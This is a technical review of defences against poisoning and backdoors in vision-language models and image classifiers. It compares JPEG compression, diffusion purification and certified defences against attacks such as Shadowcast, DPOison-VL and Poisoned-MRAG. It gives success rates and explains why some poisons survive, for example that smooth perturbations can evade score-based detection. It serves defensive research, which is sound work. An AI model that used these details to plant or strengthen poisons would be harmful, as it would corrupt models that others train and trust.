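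Lin and colleagues cut one purifier from 200 network runs to 4, which makes cleaning a whole dataset far more practical. On unattacked shopping pages, the agent lost 3.0 percentage points of accuracy with either version, and both versions protected it about equally well against the attacks.

### Resizing and tiling

Many purifiers use a public diffusion model that works on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Training images are often larger, so the trainer must either shrink them to this size or cut them into tiles.

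Shrinking the image is simple and averages away some fine perturbations before any noise is added, but it also destroys small print, and enlarging the output does not restore it. Tiling keeps the original resolution. Lin and colleagues cut each image into 256-pixel tiles that overlap by 32 pixels, purified each tile separately, and blended the overlaps gradually to avoid visible seams. A page of 960 by 540 pixels needs 15 of these tiles. GrIDPure also uses overlapping tiles but takes a plain average where they overlap.

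When Lin and colleagues increased the overlap by starting a new tile every 128 pixels, accuracy on attacked pages fell to 74%, from 85% or more with wider spacing. With only 60 pages, this drop may be partly chance. Averaging several versions of each pixel may also cancel some of the random changes that disrupt the attack.

Tiling also gives the attacker an advantage that shrinking does not. Suppose again that the stored image is four times as wide and high as the vision encoder's input, so the attacker changes 4-by-4-pixel patches. At full size, the step-100 noise averages out to about 0.085 over each patch, not much more than the perturbation's 0.063. If the trainer shrinks the image first, each patch becomes one pixel and receives the full noise of 0.34. A trainer who tiles to preserve text may therefore need a higher noise level.

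### Randomness in the output

Diffusion purification must add fresh random noise during noising, denoising or both to remove a perturbation, so purifying the same image twice gives two different results. Diffusion models can also noise an image deterministically, but Zhang and colleagues point out that running this process forwards and then backwards returns the input exactly, including the perturbation.

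Nie and colleagues added random noise to images, then compared random with deterministic denoising. Under a strong attack, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 71% with random denoising and 40% with deterministic denoising. Much of this protection comes from the attacker not knowing the random numbers. When Liu and Wei let an attacker optimise against the exact random numbers the purifier would use, accuracy under a different attack fell from 72% to 24%.

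A poisoner is in a weaker position because the trainer draws the random numbers after the poisons are finished. But not every poisoned image has to work. A perturbation that survives most runs could still influence training, especially across dozens of poisons.

Lin and colleagues handled the randomness of purification at inference by purifying the input up to 20 times and combining the model's answers. Training has no direct equivalent. The trainer can save one purified copy of each image or purify the images afresh for every pass through the data. Fresh copies prevent the model from learning the purifier's random errors, but they do not help with a coarse remnant of the perturbation that appears in every copy. Averaging several copies into one image would blur any detail that differs between them.

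### Choosing the noise from the image

A fixed noise level removes as much detail from clean images as from poisoned ones. Three newer methods are designed to add noise only where it is needed. All three were tested on images perturbed at inference.

*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise within an image. It marks the regions where a classifier's internal activations are strongest and combines them into an attention mask. It then adds strong noise to the masked regions and weak noise to the rest. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the strong noise was at step 400 and the weak noise at step 200, or about 2.0 and 0.72 per pixel.

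Denoising then has two stages. In the first, the diffusion model rebuilds only the masked regions, until the strong noise has come down to the weaker level. To give the model context at each step, the purifier takes the surroundings from the input image and adds the matching amount of noise. In the second stage, the model denoises the whole image normally. Pei and colleagues also repeatedly add some noise back and remove it in one jump, which helps the rebuilt regions fit their surroundings.

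For a VLM, the activations can come from the vision encoder, but using them with a Shadowcast poison means relying on features the attacker has manipulated.

**SSNI** (Sample-specific Score-aware Noise Injection), by Sun and colleagues, sets a separate noise level for each image. A network estimates the score, a vector that points towards images that are more probable under the distribution of clean images. This vector tends to be longer for unusual images, and on CIFAR-10 its length grew steadily as Sun and colleagues increased the perturbation. SSNI converts the length into a noise level, so images that look clean receive less noise. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a dog as a frog after purification at step 100 but labelled it correctly after purification at step 60.

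**DiffCAP** (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*) uses the vision encoder to decide when to stop adding noise. It adds noise 10 steps at a time and encodes the image after each increment. When two successive feature vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops adding noise and denoises the image. Fu and colleagues set this threshold by noising 100 pairs of clean and perturbed images until the similarities of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then taking the average for the clean group.

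DiffCAP also proves that, under certain conditions, enough noise restores the original classification. For a perturbation of 8/255 across a whole photo, however, the theorem would require noise of about 5 per pixel, even with a classifier that errs less than once in a million tries under that noise. DiffCAP normally stops adding noise far below that level. Features can also stabilise without being correct. For example, the features of a poisoned photo of Biden might in principle stabilise while still resembling Trump's.

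Fu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 caption images perturbed by 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. DiffCAP beat DiffPure at both fixed noise levels they tried, steps 20 and 75. At step 20, DiffPure fell furthest behind on the strongest perturbation, as one would expect from too little noise, while at step 75 it trailed by a similar margin at all three strengths.

Lin and colleagues found no such advantage on shopping pages with perturbations of up to 64. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's mask, so that the whole page got the weaker noise, made no clear difference to accuracy with or without an attack. SSNI set the noise level at about step 78 on average for clean product photos, and less than one step higher when the same photos carried a coarse perturbation. A fixed level of step 175 reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than SSNI did and protected the agent better.

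The size and shape of the perturbations probably explain the disagreement. The score network detects fine changes as unusual, but smooth ones can resemble ordinary shading. Poisons usually stay within 8/255, closer to Fu and colleagues' conditions, but an attacker could make them smooth. A trainer using an adaptive method can guard against this by setting a minimum noise level, as Fu and colleagues did for perturbations above 4/255. Their minimum was step 40, where the noise is about 0.14 per pixel, roughly twice a perturbation of 8/255. Averaged over an 8 by 8 block, that noise falls below 0.02, so coarse patterns would need a higher minimum.

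## Attack success after purifying vision-language training images

At least three teams have purified images, trained a VLM on them and then measured the attack's success. Two tested only JPEG compression against malicious poisons, and it stopped some attacks but not others. The third compared JPEG compression with diffusion purification on a protective poison, and each undid only part of the poison's effect.

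### JPEG against malicious poisons

Xu and colleagues compressed every training image, clean and poisoned, before fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, as a trainer who did not know which images were poisoned would have to do. Their feature-collision attack, Shadowcast, remained effective in three of four tasks, even though they had not designed these poisons to withstand compression.

Two of the four tasks are the politician and dashboard-light swaps described earlier. In the other two, the attacker wants the trained model to make a misleading argument instead of giving a wrong name, by describing a hamburger and fries as healthy food or video games as good for children's physical health. A language model judged whether each answer did so, and its judgments matched those of human raters 99% of the time.

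The video-game results need a different baseline from the others because a model trained only on clean data already called gaming good for physical health on about half of the test images. A 50% success rate on this task would therefore mean that JPEG had removed all of the poison's effect.

The main text of the Shadowcast paper does not give the JPEG quality, which makes the result hard to apply. Low quality settings remove far more of a fine perturbation than moderate ones, so a much lower setting might still stop Shadowcast even though the attack worked at the one tested.

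Jian and Yang tested JPEG on DPOison-VL, their attack on preference tuning, using the small model Qwen3-VL-2B and poison rates from 1% to 8%. The outcome depended heavily on the task:

- The identity attack, which makes the model call Trump Biden, still reached a high success rate at moderate poison rates.
- The traffic-light attack needed more poison than it did without a defence but still reached substantial success.
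- The car-colour attack had limited success even at the highest poison rates.

Jian and Yang suggest that the car-colour perturbations are less robust to the loss of frequency detail. This attack was the weakest to begin with, which may also matter. They found that during undefended training, the model's average preference for the correct colour fell only to around zero after two epochs. The model was then close to switching from one answer to the other, so even a slight weakening of the poison could have restored the correct answer. JPEG's heavier compression of colour is a less convincing explanation, because the traffic-light attack also concerns colour and survived.

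Jian and Yang's theory helps explain why one attack needed more poison while another hardly worked at any rate. They give each training example a score for how much a small training step on it would lower the model's preference for the correct answer. Let $\bar\psi_p$ be the average score of the poisons, $\bar\psi_c$ the average score of the clean examples and $\rho$ the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. They prove that training reverses the average preference if

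$$\bar\psi_p > \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad \rho > \frac{\kappa - \bar\psi_c}{\bar\psi_p - \kappa}.$$

The threshold $\kappa$ depends on how strongly the model prefers the correct answer at the start and on the details of training.

Suppose $\bar\psi_c$ is 0, $\kappa$ is 1 and $\bar\psi_p$ is 51. The attacker then needs a poison rate of 2%. If JPEG halves the poisons' average score, the required rate rises to about 4%. If JPEG lowers the score to 2, the attacker needs as many poisons as clean examples, and at 1 or below the condition fails at every rate. Halving the score resembles the traffic-light result, and the larger reductions resemble the car-colour result.

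These numbers are only illustrative, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a different optimiser. But the formula shows why testing a defence at a single poison rate can mislead. A defence that stops an attack at 2% poison may fail against the same attack at 5%, and the trainer does not know how much poison the dataset contains.

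The DPOison-VL test also differs from real use because Jian and Yang compressed only the poisoned images. Accuracy on unattacked test images stayed stable, but this is weak evidence about how JPEG affects clean accuracy, since the clean comparisons were never compressed. It is harder to judge how compressing only the poisons affected attack success. Most of the clean comparisons concern general descriptions or yes-or-no questions about objects, so compressing them too might change little. But when only the poisons carry JPEG artefacts, the model could learn to link the attacker's answer to those artefacts, which are less present in the test photos. The test would then make JPEG look more effective than it is.

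Both teams also tried random resizing and cropping, which many developers already use during training. Shadowcast remained effective in all four tasks. DPOison-VL's identity attack still succeeded about 90% of the time with 3% poison, and its traffic-light attack succeeded about as often with 4%. JPEG was therefore somewhat more useful than resizing and cropping against Shadowcast, but neither defence reliably protected against either attack.

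### JPEG and diffusion on protected photos

Miao and colleagues tested the protective poison DP²-VL against JPEG compression and DiffPure, applying each to protected photos before fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA. "Attack success" here is the share of test cases in which the model correctly identifies the person or a private fact, so a higher number means purification weakened the poison more.

The data cover seven scenarios. One is about identity alone, and the others are about what people own or their relationships with partners, relatives, friends, classmates and colleagues. Each scenario has ten people with about 25 images per person, some of them synthetic. Miao and colleagues tested with brief prompts, such as a request to describe the image, and with complex prompts containing direct questions about private facts.

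The table shows the identity scenario. The share recovered is the rise in success after purification, divided by the gap in success between protected and unprotected photos. For DiffPure with 100 steps and brief prompts, this is $(28.15 - 2.14)/(94.00 - 2.14)$, or 28%.

| Training photos | Success, brief prompts (%) | Share recovered | Success, complex prompts (%) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
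| Protected, not purified | 2.14 | 0% | 7.19 | 0% |
| Protected, JPEG quality 75 | 16.50 | 16% | 19.33 | 14% |
| Protected, JPEG quality 50 | 24.40 | 24% | 27.55 | 23% |
| Protected, DiffPure 250 steps | 22.30 | 22% | 26.80 | 22% |
| Protected, DiffPure 100 steps | 28.15 | 28% | 31.42 | 28% |
| Unprotected | 94.00 | 100% | 95.21 | 100% |

The best treatment recovered just over a quarter of the loss caused by the poison. DiffPure with 100 steps beat JPEG at quality 50 on every measure in all seven scenarios, but only by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Success did not exceed 36.5% in any scenario with either method. Since JPEG did better at quality 50 than at 75, an even lower quality might have closed the gap with DiffPure.

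DiffPure did worse with 250 steps than with 100. The step counts most likely refer to the noise level, in which case the noise per pixel was almost three times as strong at 250. Miao and colleagues suggest that this much purification also destroys details that identify people.

Testing that explanation would require a model fine-tuned on unprotected photos that had gone through the same purification, which their tables do not include. Without this control, readers cannot tell how much of the remaining loss comes from surviving poison and how much from damage to the faces. If training on purified clean photos gave only 60% success, for example, purification could achieve at most 60%, and DiffPure with 100 steps would have recovered 45% of the possible gain instead of 28%.

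The measured recovery could also be too high. When Miao and colleagues applied a 5 by 5 Gaussian blur to the protected photos, success in the identity scenario rose to 32.4% with brief prompts and 38.6% with complex ones, more than DiffPure achieved. But under heavy blur, the model tended to repeat memorised training answers whatever image it received. A model that does this will sometimes name the right person without recognising anyone. JPEG and DiffPure also remove detail, so the same behaviour may account for some of their apparent recovery. Showing the model photos of strangers and counting how often it gave a memorised name would help settle this.

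The proportion of photos that were protected is not restated for the purification results. It was almost certainly 100%, because success with 80% protected and no purification was higher than in any of the purified results.

A model's answers may also not reflect how far the features have moved. Miao and colleagues plotted the features of clean and protected photos in two dimensions. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the two groups were closer but still visibly apart, and after DiffPure with 100 steps they overlapped more. This agrees with the ranking in the table, although such plots can distort distances and can't replace measuring them.

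Purification could remove more than a quarter of a malicious poison's effect, despite the low recovery here. Every photo in this test was poisoned, while a malicious attacker usually controls a few percent of the data. Miao and colleagues also optimised their perturbations to withstand random changes such as blur and noise, unlike those in the standard Shadowcast poisons.

A protective poison works as long as an image's features stay far enough from their original values, in almost any direction, whereas Shadowcast works only if they stay close to a specific target, such as the features of a Trump photo. Purification that moves the features part of the way back could therefore break Shadowcast while leaving much of the protection intact. This is only a prediction, but a trainer could test it with little compute if the vision encoder is frozen.

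### Why inference tests are useful when the encoder is frozen

Fine-tuning a VLM for every purification setting takes a lot of compute. Purifying a perturbed image and testing it on an already trained model is much quicker, and many more researchers have done this. If the encoder is frozen during fine-tuning, these tests are also informative about training.

Let $F$ be the vision encoder and $D$ the purifier. During fine-tuning, the connector and language model receive a poisoned image $x_p$ only as the features $F(D(x_p))$. If these equal $F(D(x_d))$, the features of the purified clean original $x_d$, both images give the same loss and weight update, so the perturbation has no effect on training. This holds for gradient alignment as well as feature collision, because the gradient on the poisoned example depends on the image only through its features.

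If the encoder $F$ is frozen, the gap between the two sets of features doesn't change during training. A trainer can therefore make test poisons, purify them together with the clean originals and measure the gap without training a model. If the trainer also fine-tunes the encoder, the gap can change during training, so the measurement gives only its initial value.

Most inference experiments report the model's answers instead of its features. A VLM may correctly name Biden in a purified poison even though the image's features are still shifted slightly towards Trump. The shift is harmless in one answer, but its effect could add up when a model trains on 50 images with the same shift. Inference tests can also be too pessimistic about the defence. A leftover perturbation that makes the model describe a dog as a cushion won't necessarily teach it any answer an attacker wants.

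### Perturbed images at inference

The following results come from images perturbed at inference, with no poisoned training. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) altered photos so that VLMs would caption them wrongly. The perturbations were optimised on the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 and concentrated on the parts of each photo that matched a short description of it. The perturbation budget averaged 8/255 per pixel. An AI judge then decided whether the new caption still fitted the photo.

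The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, in percent.

| VLM | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 55.4 | 34.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.8 |
| InternVL3 | 41.2 | 28.3 | 23.2 |
| OpenFlamingo | 99.6 | 74.4 | 54.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 38.6 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 33.2 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Mean of the eight | 42.0 | 28.9 | 25.8 |

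Zhang and colleagues report means of 43.25% without a defence and 29.39% with JPEG. These differ slightly from the means calculated from their own figures for the eight models, but the ranking is the same.

DiffPure's advantage comes mostly from OpenFlamingo. Without that model, mean attack success is 22.4% for JPEG and 21.8% for DiffPure. JPEG did better on three of the eight models. These results and the small gap in the protected-photo experiment give little reason to expect diffusion to be far better than JPEG in general.

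The LLaVA row is the most relevant to poisoning because LLaVA uses the same CLIP encoder on which Zhang and colleagues optimised the perturbations. A Shadowcast attacker who downloads the victim's encoder can also optimise on it directly. When Zhang and colleagues optimised on other encoders instead, undefended success against LLaVA fell from 55.4% to between 19.6% and 36.6%. Much of the attack's success therefore depends on matching the encoder. With the matching encoder, JPEG removed only 38% of the attack's success and DiffPure 44%.

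Some of the remaining "success" may come from the purification itself, because a blurry or slightly repainted photo can lead to a wrong caption without any attack. The comparison does not include purified clean photos to check for this. The attack is also easier than poisoning because any wrong caption counts as a success. A poison has to push the model towards one specific wrong answer, so purification should disrupt it more easily.

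### Perturbed images in a retrieval database

Feature collision has also been used to attack retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for entries similar to the user's question and passes the best matches to the model. The attack places poisoned images in the database, and the VLM is not trained on them.

In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) inserted five malicious image-text pairs per target question into databases of 481,782 pairs (InfoSeek) and 335,135 pairs (OVEN). Each question came with an image, and the system retrieved the three pairs most similar to the question and image together. The malicious text began with a copy of the question, to make retrieval more likely, followed by a false description that would lead the VLM to the wrong answer.

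The mismatched version of the attack paired the user's image with the false text. The perturbed version used a new picture generated to match the false text, with a perturbation optimised so that the retrieval encoder would place the pair close to the user's question. This is a form of feature collision, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

Without a defence, the perturbed pairs produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time on InfoSeek and 86% on OVEN across eight VLMs, and the mismatched pairs did so 98% and 94% of the time. With the budget reduced to 8/255, the perturbed pairs still succeeded 74% and 64% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

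Liu and colleagues then purified every image in the OVEN database, along with the malicious ones. Their purifier applies a linear transformation to remove the perturbation, then restores the picture's content with a diffusion model. For the perturbed pairs, the share of retrieved results that were malicious fell by 65 percentage points, and the rate of attacker-chosen answers fell by 66 points.

Those drops are almost exactly as large as they would be if purification had erased the perturbation's effect. Before purification, the two rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the default model in these tests, were 95% and 88%, so about 30% and 22% remained. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues inserted pairs with the same kind of text but no perturbation, and the rates were 31% and 22%. The text alone probably accounts for the attack success that remained after purification.

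Purification barely helped against the mismatched pairs. Malicious retrievals fell by about 27 points, perhaps because a purified copy of the user's image no longer matched it exactly, but attacker-chosen answers fell by only 4 points. The false information was in the text, and the malicious pairs still retrieved were enough to mislead the model.

The result for perturbed pairs is the most encouraging for diffusion purification, particularly at such a large budget. It supports the prediction that an attack aimed at a specific place in feature space is fragile. But retrieval has a sharp cut-off that training lacks. A malicious pair that drops from third to fourth place has no influence on the answer, whereas a poison whose features have moved most of the way back can still influence the weights a little. The test also covered only 50 questions per database, and purification lowered accuracy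 on questions that had not been attacked.

### Visible triggers

Some defenders deal with visible triggers by removing suspicious training examples instead of cleaning the images. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, studied small patches pasted onto training images for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. They argue that patches are the more practical threat when a company fine-tunes models on customers' data, because optimised perturbations require access to the model. This is only partly true, since Shadowcast poisons made with one VLM often worked on another, though less well.

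Their method, BYE (Believe Your Eyes), starts by fine-tuning a model on the suspicious data. It then records how the model's attention is spread over the parts of each training image when it begins its answer. If $A_t$ is the share of attention on image token $t$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t A_t \log A_t$$

is high when attention is spread widely and zero when it is all on one token. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens, so the maximum is about 6.4. Rong and colleagues found that a trigger patch draws attention to itself and lowers the entropy in certain layers. BYE finds the layers in which the training examples form two distinct groups, averages the entropy over those layers and discards the examples in the lower group. The trainer then fine-tunes a new model on the rest. This reduced attack success to near zero while preserving performance on clean tasks.

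BYE would probably miss Shadowcast and DPOison-VL, because their perturbations cover the whole image and leave no single patch to attract the model's attention. A trainer worried about both kinds of attack could purify the images and then run BYE on them, but this would require fine-tuning the model twice.

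## Results from poisoned image classifiers and image generators

Researchers have run many more controlled purification tests on image classifiers than on VLMs. In the most common tests, JPEG compression and diffusion denoising both reduce attack success to almost nothing. Both work less well when the poison is stronger or coarser, or when the attacker knows which features the victim will use, as with a frozen vision encoder.

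### JPEG and diffusion on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 dataset holds 50,000 training photos of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as horses and ships. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, compare defences for classifiers trained on it against three attacks:

- Gradient matching, which uses the same idea as DPOison-VL, perturbs 500 training photos so that the model misclassifies one chosen test photo.
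- Narcissus adds a faint pattern of up to 8/255 to 500 photos of one class. Adding the pattern to a test photo then makes the model assign the photo to that class.
- Bullseye Polytope is a form of feature collision that places the poisons' features around those of a chosen test photo.

Each cell gives attack success and then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
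|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 / 94.8 | 44.0 / 94.9 | 46.0 / 89.8 |
| JPEG | 0.0 / 90.0 | 1.8 / 92.9 | 0.0 / 90.4 |
| Diffusion (PureGen) | 0.0 / 90.9 | 1.6 / 91.0 | 0.0 / 91.5 |
| Energy-based model (PureGen) | 1.0 / 93.0 | 1.4 / 92.9 | 0.0 / 87.5 |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.0 / 92.8 | 1.6 / 94.6 | 0.0 / 91.4 |

Cheap JPEG compression matches diffusion on all three attacks, none of which was built to survive it.

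In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already published the figures in every row but the last. The JPEG row combines three quality settings because they tried several and, for each attack, reported the most effective one that did not reduce accuracy too much: 25 for gradient matching, 75 for Narcissus and 50 for Bullseye Polytope. A trainer who doesn't know the attack cannot choose this way, but using quality 50 throughout makes little difference here. At that setting, gradient matching still had 0% success and Narcissus 1.7%, with clean accuracy of about 92% in both tests.

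The lowest figures are also close to the limit of what these tests can measure. Gradient matching either succeeds or fails in each of 100 runs, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. In the Narcissus tests, a classifier with 91% accuracy misclassifies 9% of photos. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1% of photos land in the attacker's class without any attack.

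PureVQ-GAN works a little like JPEG with learned rounding. Its encoder turns a photo into an 8 by 8 grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones. A decoder then redraws the photo in a single pass. The method also purifies test photos, which may remove the Narcissus pattern from them, so its Narcissus result is not directly comparable with results from defences that clean only the training data.

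### Fine-tuning and stronger poisons

PureGen's diffusion purifier differs from DiffPure mainly in that Bhat and colleagues trained its network on only the first 250 of the 1,000 noising steps. The network cannot generate realistic pictures from pure noise, but it is better at restoring lightly noised ones. With purification from step 75, a Narcissus attack using a pattern of 16/255 succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a network trained on all the steps. Clean accuracy was also about a percentage point higher.

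The other purifier uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns lower values to more natural-looking images. It repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to lower this value, adding a little random noise each time. This method often preserved clean accuracy better than diffusion did, but it protected poorly against some stronger attacks.

The next table shows how much the JPEG setting matters in different kinds of classifier training. It gives attack success in percent.

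| Attack and training | No defence | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 25 | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch, 1% poison | 44.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus, from scratch, 1% | 44.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Narcissus, fine-tuning, 10% | 33.4 | 18.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Bullseye Polytope, known network, final layer only, 1% | 98.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

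The setting in the bottom row is the closest to Shadowcast's. The attacker knows the pretrained network, and the victim trains only a new final layer, so the features stay fixed, as they do with a frozen vision encoder. With JPEG at quality 75, more than a third of the attacks still worked. Diffusion stopped about as many attacks as JPEG at quality 25, but clean accuracy fell from 70% to 55% with diffusion and to 50% with JPEG. The energy-based model did best in this setting, with 6% attack success and 65% accuracy.

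Diffusion has a clearer advantage against stronger Narcissus attacks. When the attacker poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, an entire class, attack success was 96% without a defence, 52% with the energy-based model, 17% with JPEG at quality 25 and 6% with diffusion. When the attacker also doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255, attack success was 79% with JPEG and 69% with diffusion, so neither defence helped much.

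On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 pixel photos in 200 classes, diffusion reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 26% to 0%, while JPEG compression reduced it to 10%. But diffusion also lowered clean accuracy from 65% to 51%, compared with 60% for JPEG. The diffusion model was trained on a different photo collection, and Bhat and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that a mismatch between the diffusion model's training data and the images it denoises mainly lowers clean accuracy and has little effect on the defence.

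### A defence with a mathematical guarantee

All these results come from particular attacks, and a new attack might do better. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses noise and denoising to prove that no sufficiently small perturbation of the training images can change a classifier's answer. It adapts randomised smoothing, which provides similar guarantees for images perturbed at inference.

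The trainer adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every training image, denoises the images and trains a classifier on them. The trainer repeats this with fresh noise, ideally more than 1,000 times, and the classifiers vote on each test image. Let $p$ be a cautious lower estimate of the winning label's share of the vote. If $p$ is above one half, the label is safe against any perturbation of the training set smaller than

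$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The guarantee comes from the noise. If the attacker's changes are small compared with $\sigma$, the clean and poisoned datasets produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies. The vote shares can differ only slightly, so the attacker cannot overturn a large majority. Denoising makes the images useful for training again, and because it happens after the noise is added, it cannot bring back a difference that the noise has hidden.

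Hong and colleagues measure the radius $R$ as a Euclidean distance over the whole training set, combining the perturbations of all the images. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 96% of the vote, $R$ is about 0.44 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every value in a single CIFAR-10 photo by 2/255 uses up almost all of this distance.

The proof also assumes that the attacker can change pixels but not labels, and that the test image is unaltered, which excludes triggers such as the Narcissus pattern. The guarantee applies to the vote of many models, not to a single model trained on purified data. It ensures only that the answer stays the same, whether or not that answer was correct.

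Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers to calculate these guarantees. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise. To recover some accuracy, they suggest first training for a few epochs on the unpurified data. Contrary to their argument, the guarantee then no longer holds, because the starting weights depend directly on perturbations that no noise has masked. Starting from a model pretrained on separate, trusted data avoids this problem.

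### Tests of the certified defence

Hong and colleagues also tested the defence in practice, using one or a few models instead of thousands. They ran seven clean-label attacks 100 times each, mostly with perturbations limited to 16/255. They report that the defence reduced attack success rates to 0–16%, but two of the attacks had succeeded at most 7% of the time without any defence.

The results depended heavily on how the victim trained the model. In fine-tuning, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 0% with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, and clean accuracy hardly changed. In training from scratch, the same noise reduced gradient matching's success rate from 65% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.25 reduced attack success to 3% and accuracy to 72%.

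Some attacks succeeded more often than the summary range suggests. When Hong and colleagues limited the total Euclidean size of each perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time at $\sigma = 0.1$. This limit lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot, and noise is less able to mask such changes. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time at $\sigma = 0.1$, and only stronger noise reduced its success rate.

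Most of the failed attacks were far larger than the guarantee covers. Hong and colleagues suggest that existing attacks may be weaker than they could be, or that a better proof might give a larger radius. The first possibility is a reason for caution, since future poisons may succeed more often.

### Could the guarantee cover a VLM?

The guarantee could in principle cover some properties of a VLM's answers, but not at a budget of 8/255.

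Free-form text is the easier problem to solve. A thousand fine-tuned VLMs would rarely produce the same sentence, so no answer would win a majority. But a trainer could sort the answers into categories, for example by whether they call Trump "Biden", and count the votes for each category. The proof works for any question with a fixed set of outcomes, so it would protect this one property of the answer but not the rest of the text.

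Image size is a much harder problem. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5, has 338,688 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of

$$\sqrt{338{,}688} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 18.3.$$

Treating the whole dataset as one long vector gives a distance of $\sqrt{50} \times 18.3$, or about 129, for 50 such poisons. Hong and colleagues instead add up the 50 distances, which is less favourable to the defence.

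Even if 10,000 models all made the same prediction, the cautious estimate of $p$ at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.9993, and $R$ would be about $3.2\sigma$. Covering 50 poisons would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 40, and covering one would require almost 6, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. At either level, the denoiser would have to generate nearly the whole image itself, and the model would learn little from it.

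Larger images make this worse. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a single poisoned image has a distance of about 56. A tighter proof would have to certify a far larger radius to be useful, so tests against actual attacks remain the main evidence for VLMs.

### Poisons that cover the whole training set

Protective poisons for classifiers usually alter every training image, so the trainer has no clean majority to rely on. A defence succeeds if the trained model regains its accuracy on clean test photos.

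Image Shortcut Squeezing, a simple method from Liu et al. (2023), uses JPEG compression against fine-grained poisons and greyscale conversion against coarse ones, many of which depend on colour. The name refers to the shortcuts that models learn from such poisons.

In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) retested greyscale conversion and JPEG compression on CIFAR-10 against nine poisons. Average accuracy was 27% without a defence, 52% with greyscale and 79% with JPEG. Greyscale almost completely undid one coarse poison but did nothing against a fine one. JPEG was more consistent, but on unpoisoned data it lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%.

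ECLIPSE is designed to counter both kinds of poison with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean data. The trainer needs a small set of trusted images, equal to 4% of the training set on CIFAR-10. They train a diffusion model on copies of these images, then add noise to each poisoned image up to step 100 and denoise it. To remove any remaining poison, they convert 40% of the images to greyscale and add a little more noise to all of them. Average accuracy after training on poisoned data rose to 84%, and accuracy after training on clean data was 90%.

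The extra steps were necessary. Diffusion alone restored accuracy to 87% against one fine-grained poison but only 27% against a coarse one, and accuracy averaged 60% across eight poisons. These results agree with the earlier noise calculations.

ECLIPSE has two drawbacks for VLM training. Its greyscale conversion would teach a model to answer questions about colour, such as whether a traffic light is red, from images without colour. ECLIPSE can also lower accuracy more than a weak poison does. One poison reduced accuracy only to 87%, but after ECLIPSE it was 77%. On ImageNet photos, ECLIPSE and JPEG performed almost equally, averaging 62.1% and 61.9% accuracy across poisoned and clean data with the same classifier.

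### Learning to reverse a known poison

A purifier can do much better if it has examples of the perturbation. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) assume that someone has a few unprotected images and access to the tool that adds the protection. They run the images through the tool to get before-and-after pairs, then use the pairs to train a diffusion bridge, a model that starts from a protected image and gradually turns it into the unprotected version. Because the model uses the protected image at every step, it can preserve details that DiffPure blurs.

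On CIFAR-10, 500 pairs restored accuracy to over 93% for seven of nine poisons, compared with 94% for a model trained on unprotected photos. With 4,000 pairs, the lowest accuracy among the nine was 92.9%.

Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary DiffPure on larger photos, choosing the best of four noise levels for each poison. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it recovered between 75% and 92% of the accuracy that three poisons had removed. On photos of 100 people, it recovered between 89% and 98%. DiffPure recovered only 28% in the DP²-VL test, which also involved learning to recognise faces. One likely reason for the difference is that DP²-VL's perturbations target the features of a known vision encoder and were optimised to withstand random changes.

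BridgePure is mostly useful against public protection software, because malicious poisoners do not usually give the trainer a tool for producing pairs of clean and poisoned images. A trainer could imitate a known attack such as Shadowcast to generate these pairs, then train a purifier on them. It is unclear whether the purifier would also reverse a new attack, since it learns the style of perturbation in its training examples.

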